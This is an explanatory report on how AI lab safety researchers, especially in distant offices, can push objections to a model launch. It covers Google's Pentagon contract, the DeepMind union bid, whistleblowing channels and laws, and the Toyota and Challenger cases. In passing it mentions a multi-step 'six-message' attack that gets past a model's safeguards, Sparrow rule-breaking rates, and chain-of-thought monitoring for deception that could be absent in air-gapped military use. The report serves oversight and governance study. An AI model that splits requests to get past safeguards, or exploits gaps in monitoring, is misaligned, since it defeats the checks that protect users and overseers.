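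Google signed the contract by the end of the month. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that it covers Gemini models on classified networks, for any lawful government purpose. Turner learned of the contract at 11:45 at night from a chat group outside the company. It says the models should not be used for certain purposes, but he considers that wording non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's terms. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". On 1 May the US Department of War named Google one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

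More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter to Pichai against the contract. Nolan places the letter after Google signed the contract, while Turner remembers adding his name the weekend before the news came out. Turner's version fits the letter's request that Pichai refuse classified work. Google went ahead with the contract either way. Turner left on 9 June.

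On the four-step scale of influence, Turner's proposal barely reached the first step. Hassabis received it and passed it on, but there is no sign that anyone who could change the contract considered it before Google signed. Turner got that far by ignoring the normal channels, and his managers might have held that against him. It seems that being near headquarters got him a lunch with the chief scientist but was not enough to get a decision.

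Nearly all of this evidence comes from Turner, which is an obvious weakness. He allows that the policy staff may have had a good reason for their silence. He also knew of one senior person who was working hard to stop the contract, and there may have been others. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible but far from certain, since Google might have refused to give in to such a threat.

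### Why protest worked in 2018

Google's staff had stopped a military contract before. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. More than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published its AI principles a few days later.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
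|---|---|---|
| Signatures against it | More than 4,000 | More than 580 |
| Employees at Alphabet | About 85,000 | About 190,000 |
| Share who signed | About 5% | About 0.3% |
| Military use at issue | Analysing drone video | Any lawful purpose |
| Known penalty for a company that refused | None | Designation as a supply-chain risk |
| Outcome | Google let the contract end | Google signed |

The simplest explanation for the 2026 protest's failure is that fewer people took part. The share of staff who signed the Maven letter in 2018 was about 15 times as large. But the organisers of that letter had months to collect names, while the 2026 protesters had much less time. Some employees may also have kept quiet because Google had dismissed dozens of people in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The small number of signatures could therefore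 be partly a result of Google's tougher line, as well as a cause of the protest's failure.

Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google gave up its Project Maven contract, which managers had told staff was worth about $9 million, and the government did not punish it. In 2026 the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Google had many government contracts and was fighting the government's antitrust lawsuits. Competition was probably a smaller part of the change. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements in 2026, but other companies had also been willing to take on Maven's work in 2018.

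The protesters of 2018 could also point to a particular use, since everyone understood what analysing drone video might lead to. A contract for any lawful purpose has no single use to object to, and on a classified network Google may never find out what the military does with the model. Google's behaviour offers some support for this explanation. The company stopped bidding for a military drone contract in 2026, apparently after an internal ethics review. It could still refuse work that was plainly about weapons while accepting a contract that might include the same work without naming it.

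The threat to Google and the vagueness of the contract probably explain more than the number of signatures, because both would have remained even if 4,000 people had signed again. Still, some Pentagon officials hesitated over Google in 2026 because they remembered the 2018 victory over Maven.

### Contracts and the safety of models

The Pentagon dispute was about a customer, so Turner had no test result like the six-message attack to show executives. Google's leaders knew what the Pentagon was asking for and disagreed with him about whether to provide it. Because they didn't depend on him for information, he had little real authority over the decision.

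His failure is therefore weak evidence about how Google would respond to a serious test result. Google might refuse its safety staff a say over customers and still delay a model if they found a fault. A few releases suggest that DeepMind's caution can cause such delays, though each also has other explanations.

DeepMind could hold back its own chatbot, but that didn't keep Google from launching one. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice. People who tried to make it break the rules succeeded about 8% of the time. DeepMind presented Sparrow as research and didn't release it to the public. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in March 2023 Google responded with Bard, a chatbot built on a model from its own researchers in California.

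Google showed more caution over Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models. It announced the model in December 2023 but did not release it until February 2024, saying it was completing safety checks, including attacks on the model by outside testers. This may be a delay for safety, the third step on the scale. But Google was also still improving the model's answers, and in its announcement it did not separate the two reasons or credit any particular office.

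DeepMind consulted more than 50 specialists about the risks and benefits of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, before launching it in May 2024. It first offered the model through a website with limits on what users could do, and withheld the code. The limits made misuse harder and also protected Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which wanted to use the model commercially. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later, after scientists complained that they couldn't check the results.

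Models can be late for reasons other than safety, so a missed release date alone doesn't show that a safety team caused the delay. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected the model's coding abilities, and none of them is reported to have mentioned safety tests.

A contract can also undo work on a model's safety. DeepMind's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated computers that send nothing back to Google. Google's staff couldn't read the model's reasoning, and the military may not have people trained to do it. If he is right, a safeguard that DeepMind's researchers relied on when they judged the model safe could be missing when one of its most powerful customers uses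 it.

This kind of argument might have given the safety team more influence than an appeal to the old pledge. The team knows more than the executives about the fact at issue, and could have used the argument to request something short of refusal, such as a condition that the military monitor the model itself. The public doesn't know whether anyone made that request during the negotiations.

### The London union bid

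Staff in London took a different approach and tried to bargain collectively. Their campaign began after Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of voters in an April 2026 ballot supported seeking union recognition, but that only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) could vote. The result therefore did not show how many of their colleagues agreed.

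The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked for recognition in early May. They sent the request to Google UK rather than DeepMind's legal entity, which has no employees. Workers wanted a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. Google had promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board twelve years earlier.

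Google declined on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This opened a period of 20 working days that the two sides could extend, according to Reuters (2026). They disagreed even about which staff the union would represent. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarised a report by WIRED, which saw the application. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith from the start.

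The committee first has to decide whether the unions have enough support for a ballot. Staff expect a ballot within months. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the unions would win if more people voted for them than against them, and would then bargain for about 1,200 employees. Bot Mutiny puts the number at roughly 1,000 and describes them as staff in product-focused roles. If that description is right, some safety researchers may not be included.

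The recognition process can be slow, and unions sometimes lose. The CWU applied in May 2025 for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and in June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to it. A new law has since given unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

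Winning the ballot would not give the staff a say over releases. The compulsory recognition schedule of a 1992 Act defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays. An employer can agree to discuss more, but the committee can't force it to. Google used the same three words when it declined the request in May, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues that its employees can't bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. That is correct in the sense that the law doesn't require DeepMind to bargain over them. Even on pay, an employer has to negotiate but can refuse to agree.

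A union could still have an indirect effect. Its officials can speak for staff who are afraid to object alone, and to keep researchers it can't easily replace, Google might accept a right to refuse work on moral grounds. That right would protect the person who refuses, but it might not stop the project, because Google could give the work to a team in California. It would delay a release only if enough people with the same rare skill refused together.

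A strike would put more pressure on Google, and one former employee told Steinhorn that AI companies couldn't afford one. But British law protects strikers only in disputes that are mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the allocation of duties. A strike for the right to refuse certain work might qualify, while one to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract probably wouldn't.

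That former employee was Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had worked on saving energy in electricity grids. Biddle reported in October that she had resigned over the military contracts (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori also published her employment agreement, which barred staff from criticising DeepMind for the rest of their lives.

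Her protest helped force a change in how the company treats former staff, and DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). The military contracts stayed in place. Google gave up little by changing the clause and ended an embarrassment, while cancelling a contract would have meant a fight with a government. The change is still useful for safety, because researchers who leave DeepMind may soon be able to describe its faults in public. Legal protection for current employees who do so is a separate matter.

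### Control moves to Mountain View

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that the change would let him "focus on the big picture". Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai.

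Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View. According to Business Today (2026), he is responsible for developing the Gemini models, research on the most advanced AI, and the Gemini app and developer teams. So one person in California oversees both the development of a model and the products that depend on its being ready on time. A researcher in London who wants to delay Gemini can no longer appeal to a chief executive in the same city. Hassabis is still in London, but as chairman he would presumably have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

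Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way. Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some staff saw Kavukcuoglu's lower job title as a sign that DeepMind mattered less within Google.

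A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to Mountain View. The company said that it remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts could be largely true, because research autonomy doesn't include a say over releases.

The three engineers spoke anonymously and can't represent a laboratory of thousands. They may also have read too much into a single appointment, because some of the shift had happened earlier. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, with the job of speeding up the use of DeepMind's models in Google's products, and Kavukcuoglu then moved from London to California, according to Reuters. A source told Axios that he had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. If that is right, researchers in London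 had lost easy access to the person running the releases before Hassabis changed his title.

The move may hurt the people testing Gemini in London less than the distance suggests. Kavukcuoglu spent years at DeepMind there, and those who worked with him already know him if they need to warn him about a model. Newer colleagues don't have that advantage, and each year fewer of the testers will have worked in the same office as him.

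## How can a researcher in a distant office take an objection higher?

A safety researcher who thinks a launch should wait can tell a manager, a safety lead, the company's internal reporting channel, a director, a government body or the public. Companies and legislators designed most of the formal routes to uncover broken rules and protect the people who report them, and these routes can take weeks. The fastest routes depend on knowing the right person. The London researcher has one week before the launch, and the routes that offer anonymity or legal protection will usually take longer than that.

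### The manager and the safety lead

A researcher would normally report the six-message attack to their manager first, which is the route OpenAI prefers. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) says it is often best for staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. The company expects managers to take concerns seriously and "promptly escalate" them. This route isn't anonymous, but a message can reach San Francisco the same day.

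The message can also stop at any manager who does nothing. If a warning has to go through three people and each passes it on 80% of the time, it will reach the executive about 51% of the time. Also sending it through a second chain of three such people would raise that to about 76%, if the two chains fail independently. The researcher would therefore do well to tell a safety lead as well as the manager.

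The best person to reach is probably the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, or a member of the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI. The choice is harder at Google DeepMind, where it is unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts graded nine AI companies.

Objecting openly can be risky, or at least look risky. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination, which she denied, and said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the doubt alone may discourage colleagues from objecting.

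### OpenAI's reporting line

If the manager won't act, an OpenAI researcher can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which that team manages. Researchers can report anonymously, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. According to the web page for OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, the line is open 24 hours a day, which helps staff in London. The policy also covers subsidiaries, so it applies to employees of OpenAI's UK company.

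The next step depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. If someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign it to a team without a conflict of interest, and give an update within 30 days. For an "AI Safety Concern", the policy sets no deadline. Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can conclude that they are, or take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

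Compliance therefore checks how executives made a decision more than whether they decided well. This route could help a great deal if the executives never saw the London finding, but if they read it and chose to launch anyway, Compliance could find that the process had worked and close the case.

A researcher with evidence of deliberate wrongdoing gets a fuller response than one who thinks the safeguards are too weak, which is only a safety concern. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, so an investigator would look into a claim that someone had left the six-message result out of the Safeguards Report on purpose. Even the misconduct process is too slow for a launch in a week, because the 30-day update could come about three weeks after the release.

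The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI companies' staff, criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the new version the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company. It also found serious gaps. The policy has no appeal process, and an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no direct route to the board's committee.

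AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because if most people report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve them even if the two routes are equally risky. Seeing a lawyer first is still sensible, though it takes time.

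### Anthropic's and Google's channels

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for its staff: an emergency system for possible harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel runs on an outside company's software. According to AIWI, the channel's rules cover only breaches of that policy, and Anthropic deals with other misconduct under separate policies.

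This limit matters more now that the scaling policy no longer requires a pause, because an employee may think a release is reckless but be unable to name a rule it breaks. The employee could raise the objection in the forum, but the forum isn't built for confidential reports.

Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy. Google's general code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and the company gave the Future of Life Institute more details in a survey. A DeepMind researcher can presumably read the internal rules, but outsiders can't check whether Google follows them.

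The table compares the latest scores for companies' whistleblowing policies with those in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria and gave zero where it found no information.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, November 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
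| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Meta came next with 4.7, and the other five companies scored 1.0 or less. All three leaders improved, but none scored anything for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking retaliation or how long investigations take.

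Small differences in these scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI describes it in its policy. Full marks for this would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google. The institute also gave OpenAI ten for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI could not find one in the policy. Companies' survey answers counted towards the scores too, which may explain the difference.

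A good policy also achieves little if nobody knows about it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* reports from the group's own survey that people inside AI companies are consistently unaware of their rights and the channels open to them. Awareness may be lower in a small office that joined the company recently, though the survey finding doesn't distinguish between offices.

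### The India test and a question after a meeting

One OpenAI employee warned a director without using any official channel. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test.

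Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in the New Yorker in April 2026 and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, describes how a director found out. As the director, Tasha McCauley, left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the missing review was "kind of completely ignored".

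Another director, Helen Toner, checked a different claim about the safety board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* cites Farrow's compatible version, in which Toner asked for the documents and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

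The accounts differ more about what Microsoft did in India. The New Yorker passage describes the release of an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey describes a test of GPT-4. Microsoft first denied to the New York Times in 2024 that it had used GPT-4 there. It then acknowledged small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model, and confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. So "test" seems more accurate than "release", although the people using Bing were real customers.

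Several of the people who told the story had fallen out with Altman, and McCauley and Toner later voted to dismiss him. Microsoft's admission makes the central fact hard to doubt, but there is less evidence for the conversation after the meeting.

The episode suggests that a director can learn something from a short conversation that hours of official briefings leave out. But this route depends heavily on location. The employee could speak to McCauley at the door, while a London researcher would have to be visiting San Francisco, already know a director, or ask a colleague there to raise the objection. Such contact is most useful if the researcher gives the director a question that can be settled by checking documents, such as "Did the safety board approve this?"

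The warning came too late to prevent the test. It may have contributed to the directors' loss of trust in Altman, whom they dismissed in November 2023. He returned within five days, and McCauley and Toner left the board. On the four-step scale of influence, the employee was heard by someone with power over the company but did not change the deployment. The joint safety board, despite its formal authority, did not change it either, because Microsoft ran the test without waiting for a review.

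Anthropic's staff could also approach a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but any outside review the trustees requested would probably take longer than a week.

### Warning an outside authority

OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company first. How well the law protects them depends mainly on where they work.

| Place of work | Main legal protection | Outside body for a warning about a model | If the employer retaliates |
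|---|---|---|---|
| London | Employment Rights Act 1996 | A list of regulators, mostly for other subjects | Tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit |
| Dublin and other EU offices | EU Whistleblower Directive | The EU's AI Office or a national authority | Employer has to prove that it had another reason |
| Zurich | General employment law | No dedicated body | Dismissal usually stands, with up to six months' pay |
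| San Francisco | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Employee can sue and ask for an injunction |

British law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is in another country. A report made through a procedure the employer has authorised counts as a report to the employer, so a London researcher shouldn't lose protection because Integrity Line reports go to San Francisco.

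The law is less clear about dangers that may never happen. It covers a danger that is "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read as "more probable than not" in Kraus v Penna (2003). A researcher who estimated a 14% chance of an attack on a hospital might therefore not meet this test. The better argument would be that the release will probably put patients at risk, even if an attack remains unlikely.

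A British worker who takes an objection outside the company gets the strongest protection by reporting it to a "prescribed person", a body on an official list. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for dangers at work. Members of Parliament can receive reports on any subject that another listed body covers. In 2025 the list did not include the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and no listed body was responsible for judging whether a model was ready for release.

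California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office aren't prescribed persons under British law, so a London researcher who writes to either must meet stricter conditions for legal protection, much the same as those for talking to a newspaper. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the researcher must normally have told the employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

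Researchers in EU offices can go straight to a public authority under the Whistleblower Directive. Employers with at least 50 workers must also have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for people who work with AI developers to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The Directive has protected people who report such breaches since 2 August 2026.

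A London researcher can use the tool too, but a British tribunal wouldn't apply the Directive if OpenAI retaliated. A colleague in Dublin who learned of the fault at work would be safer making the report. OpenAI's country appendix sets out EU and Irish rights but has no entry for Britain or Switzerland. OpenAI says it omits countries whose laws add nothing or don't apply to the company. That reason is doubtful for Britain, since London staff would need to know about the prescribed persons.

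Swiss protection is the weakest of the four. Parliament rejected a whistleblower law for private companies in 2020, so employees depend on general employment law and court decisions. The courts expect an employee to go to the employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. Swiss criminal law also punishes people who pass business secrets to foreign authorities or organisations, so a Zurich researcher should see a lawyer before using the EU's tool.

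California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, CalMatters (2025) reported, if they disclose a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this covers reports that a company has broken its own safety framework or made materially misleading statements about it. That could help someone whose test result had disappeared from a report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the investigation, which AIWI found missing from OpenAI's policy.

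SB 53 probably doesn't protect staff in London. Its definition of a covered employee depends on the person's work and doesn't mention where they do it, but California's courts presume that state laws don't apply abroad unless the legislature clearly intended them to. A London researcher may also work for a British subsidiary. This second obstacle is smaller, since Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to the state's broad definition of an employee and its rules on joint employers. The researcher might also argue that executives in San Francisco made the decision to retaliate.

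Even good legal protection works slowly. Victoria Woodall, a sales employee at Google in the UK, claimed that the company retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual misconduct, which Google denied. The Future of Life Institute dates the dispute from 2024, and a London tribunal dismissed her claims in 2026. A tribunal can compensate a researcher years later, but it cannot postpone the launch they objected to.

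Before a release, the quickest official contact may be one the company has already approved. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute early access to GPT-5.5 and to prototypes of its safeguards. The London researcher could suggest that the institute's testers try splitting requests, if the researcher already works with them and OpenAI allows it. Staff in San Francisco would then hear about the fault from a government body, without anyone having to become a whistleblower.

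### Going public

A researcher can reach a journalist within an hour, anonymously if the journalist agrees. But few people will know about the six-message attack, so the company may guess the source. Publishing the messages before a fix could also help attackers. The researcher could reveal that the safeguard fails without explaining how, but then readers couldn't check the claim.

OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. Its EU appendix says the law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. British law also allows it under strict conditions. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, OpenAI five and Google ten. Google's score is based partly on rules the public can't read, and it seems inconsistent with the lifelong ban on criticism in DeepMind's existing contracts.

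Staff have had more success when they went public about the rules for raising concerns. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked companies not to punish people who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of them signed anonymously.

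By then, OpenAI had come under public pressure over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. It dropped these terms from future contracts and released most former staff from them. AIWI reports that Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements. Neel Nanda, who signed the letter, still leads a research team at DeepMind. His case shows that public criticism needn't end a career there, but he is a well-known researcher and the letter didn't criticise a particular launch.

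### Resigning, or threatening to

The last option is to resign, as researchers did repeatedly in 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign too, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Alex Turner had already left DeepMind over its Pentagon contract.

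A resignation is more convincing than a memo because it costs the researcher a salary and perhaps unvested shares. It also deprives the company of skills it may need and lets the researcher speak more freely, though still bound by confidentiality. But someone who leaves can't test the next model. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain may raise fewer objections, and executives may find it easier to launch models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and has stayed at the company.

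The choice between staying and leaving depends on what a researcher can still change from inside. Someone whom executives listen to and who runs a test nobody else can run would lose a lot of influence by leaving, while someone whose warnings never get past a manager would lose little. Leaving may be easier in London than in most cities, because the AI Security Institute and other laboratories there hire people with the same skills.

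Resigning is a poor way to stop a launch that is a week away. Senior staff in Britain often have to give one to three months' notice, so the London researcher would probably still be an employee on launch day. Threatening to resign works faster, and some evidence suggests it can change a decision. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to get governments to bid against each other for its technology. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi, they abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked on policy there, said that the risk of losing staff mattered to Altman. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, says he was not serious about the plan.

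A researcher who threatens to leave can also win a promise that the company doesn't keep. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or with the team told the New Yorker that the team had received between 1% and 2%. A London researcher who is offered something in return for staying should therefore ask for a change to the coming launch, because they can check within days whether it was made.

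The largest threat to resign came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and the directors gave way within days. Those employees had jobs waiting for them and wanted the same thing as the company's investors. A few safety researchers in London who want to delay a profitable launch would have neither advantage, though they might still have leverage if they were the only people who could run the tests.

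## How have other industries given distant safety staff a say?

A researcher who has to threaten resignation to be heard has no established role in the decision. Carmakers, drug companies, banks and the US space programme have had longer to work out what that role should be, often after a disaster. Their accident reports and the laws that govern them suggest that distant safety staff need more than a hearing, and that they do better when the people who want to go ahead have to show that it is safe and when the law requires the company to report dangers to an outside authority.

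### Toyota's American staff and the sticky pedals

Until February 2010, Toyota's American staff could report a dangerous fault but couldn't order a recall. A group in Japan called Customer Quality Engineering made that decision, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which records what Toyota admitted in 2014 under a deal to avoid prosecution. The group's American arm, in Torrance, California, formally belonged to a subsidiary in Kentucky, but its staff reported to the group's leaders in Japan. Safety researchers in London may have a similar arrangement, with a British employer and a manager in California.

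On 28 August 2009, a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus near San Diego, and all four people in the car died. Around then, the Torrance staff sent Japan a memo about a different fault, which they called "critical". A plastic part in some accelerator pedals could make them stick partway down. Toyota already knew about this from Europe, where it had sent distributors repair instructions early in 2009. In September, an employee of its American sales company listed 39 warranty cases that he thought might have the same cause. The list, which gave the problem the highest priority, later went to members of the group in Japan. Also in September, Toyota reproduced the fault in an American pedal.

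In early October Toyota told the supplier to change the pedals for the American market. About two weeks later, engineers and the quality group's leaders cancelled the change, and American employees were told not to write anything about the cancellation. Toyota wanted to keep the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, from learning of the problem. In December the group in Japan refused to let the sales company send dealers a repair bulletin, which Toyota would have had to disclose to the regulator. Toyota recalled the cars on 21 January 2010, almost five months after the memo from Torrance.

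The American staff had made their case clearly, and headquarters had independently confirmed the fault. But the Americans could not bypass the people in Japan, who controlled both the recall and what the regulator was told. American law required Toyota to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one existed, so anyone who could delay that decision could also delay the deadline.

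Toyota asked a panel of outsiders, chaired by a former US transport secretary, to review its safety procedures. The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011) concluded that Toyota had centralised too much in Japan, which slowed its response to safety problems and hindered information sharing. Reports went from the regions to Japan, but little came back or passed between regions. When drivers in Japan complained that the 2007 Camry's engine was "knocking", Toyota corrected the software. American drivers described the same fault as "hesitation", and Toyota did not make the same correction in the US until almost two years later. An AI company could make this mistake if its testers in London and San Francisco gave the same attack different names.

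The panel's diagnosis fits the Camry case better than the sticky-pedal case. The panel did not investigate particular recalls or assign blame, and it published its report three years before Toyota's admissions. In the pedal case, Toyota staff in Japan had the information and concealed it, so a better channel from Torrance to Japan would probably have changed little. The American staff needed a right, or a duty, to tell the regulator themselves.

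Toyota gave its regions a larger role in recalls. In *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda* (2010), its president promised Congress a system in which each region could make recall decisions "as necessary". Jim Lentz, the head of American sales, said regional representatives would be able to appeal a recall decision for the first time, according to IBTimes' *Toyota US sales chief says family drives company's cars*. By 2011, North American executives took part directly in decisions about recalls there. The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel welcomed this, but pointed out that the new regional committees could only advise and that all the members of Toyota's new, smaller board came from Japan. It recommended a chief safety officer for each market.

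In 2011, Toyota listed greater North American autonomy over recalls among its improvements, and in 2014 it told Just Auto that it had also sped up its decisions. Neither statement gives an example of American staff winning a dispute with the head office in Japan, which would be the best evidence that the change was real.

Toyota paid a $1.2 billion penalty. The judge who accepted the deal urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible (Associated Press, 2014), but no Toyota executive is known to have faced charges over the concealment.

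### Challenger and the burden of proof

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were in Utah, about 2,000 miles from the launch pad in Florida. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets and was supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

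The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch, in Florida time:

- **5:45 p.m.** Thiokol raised its concerns in a conference call. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager in Alabama, heard a recommendation to delay. His superior Stanley Reinartz, who was in Florida, heard only questions that needed looking into.
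- **8:45 p.m.** In a second call, the engineers presented charts they had sent by fax. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.
- **10:30 p.m.** Thiokol asked for five minutes in private, muted its line and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching with photographs and a sketch. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers.
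- **11 p.m.** Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked for any other comments, and nobody spoke.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

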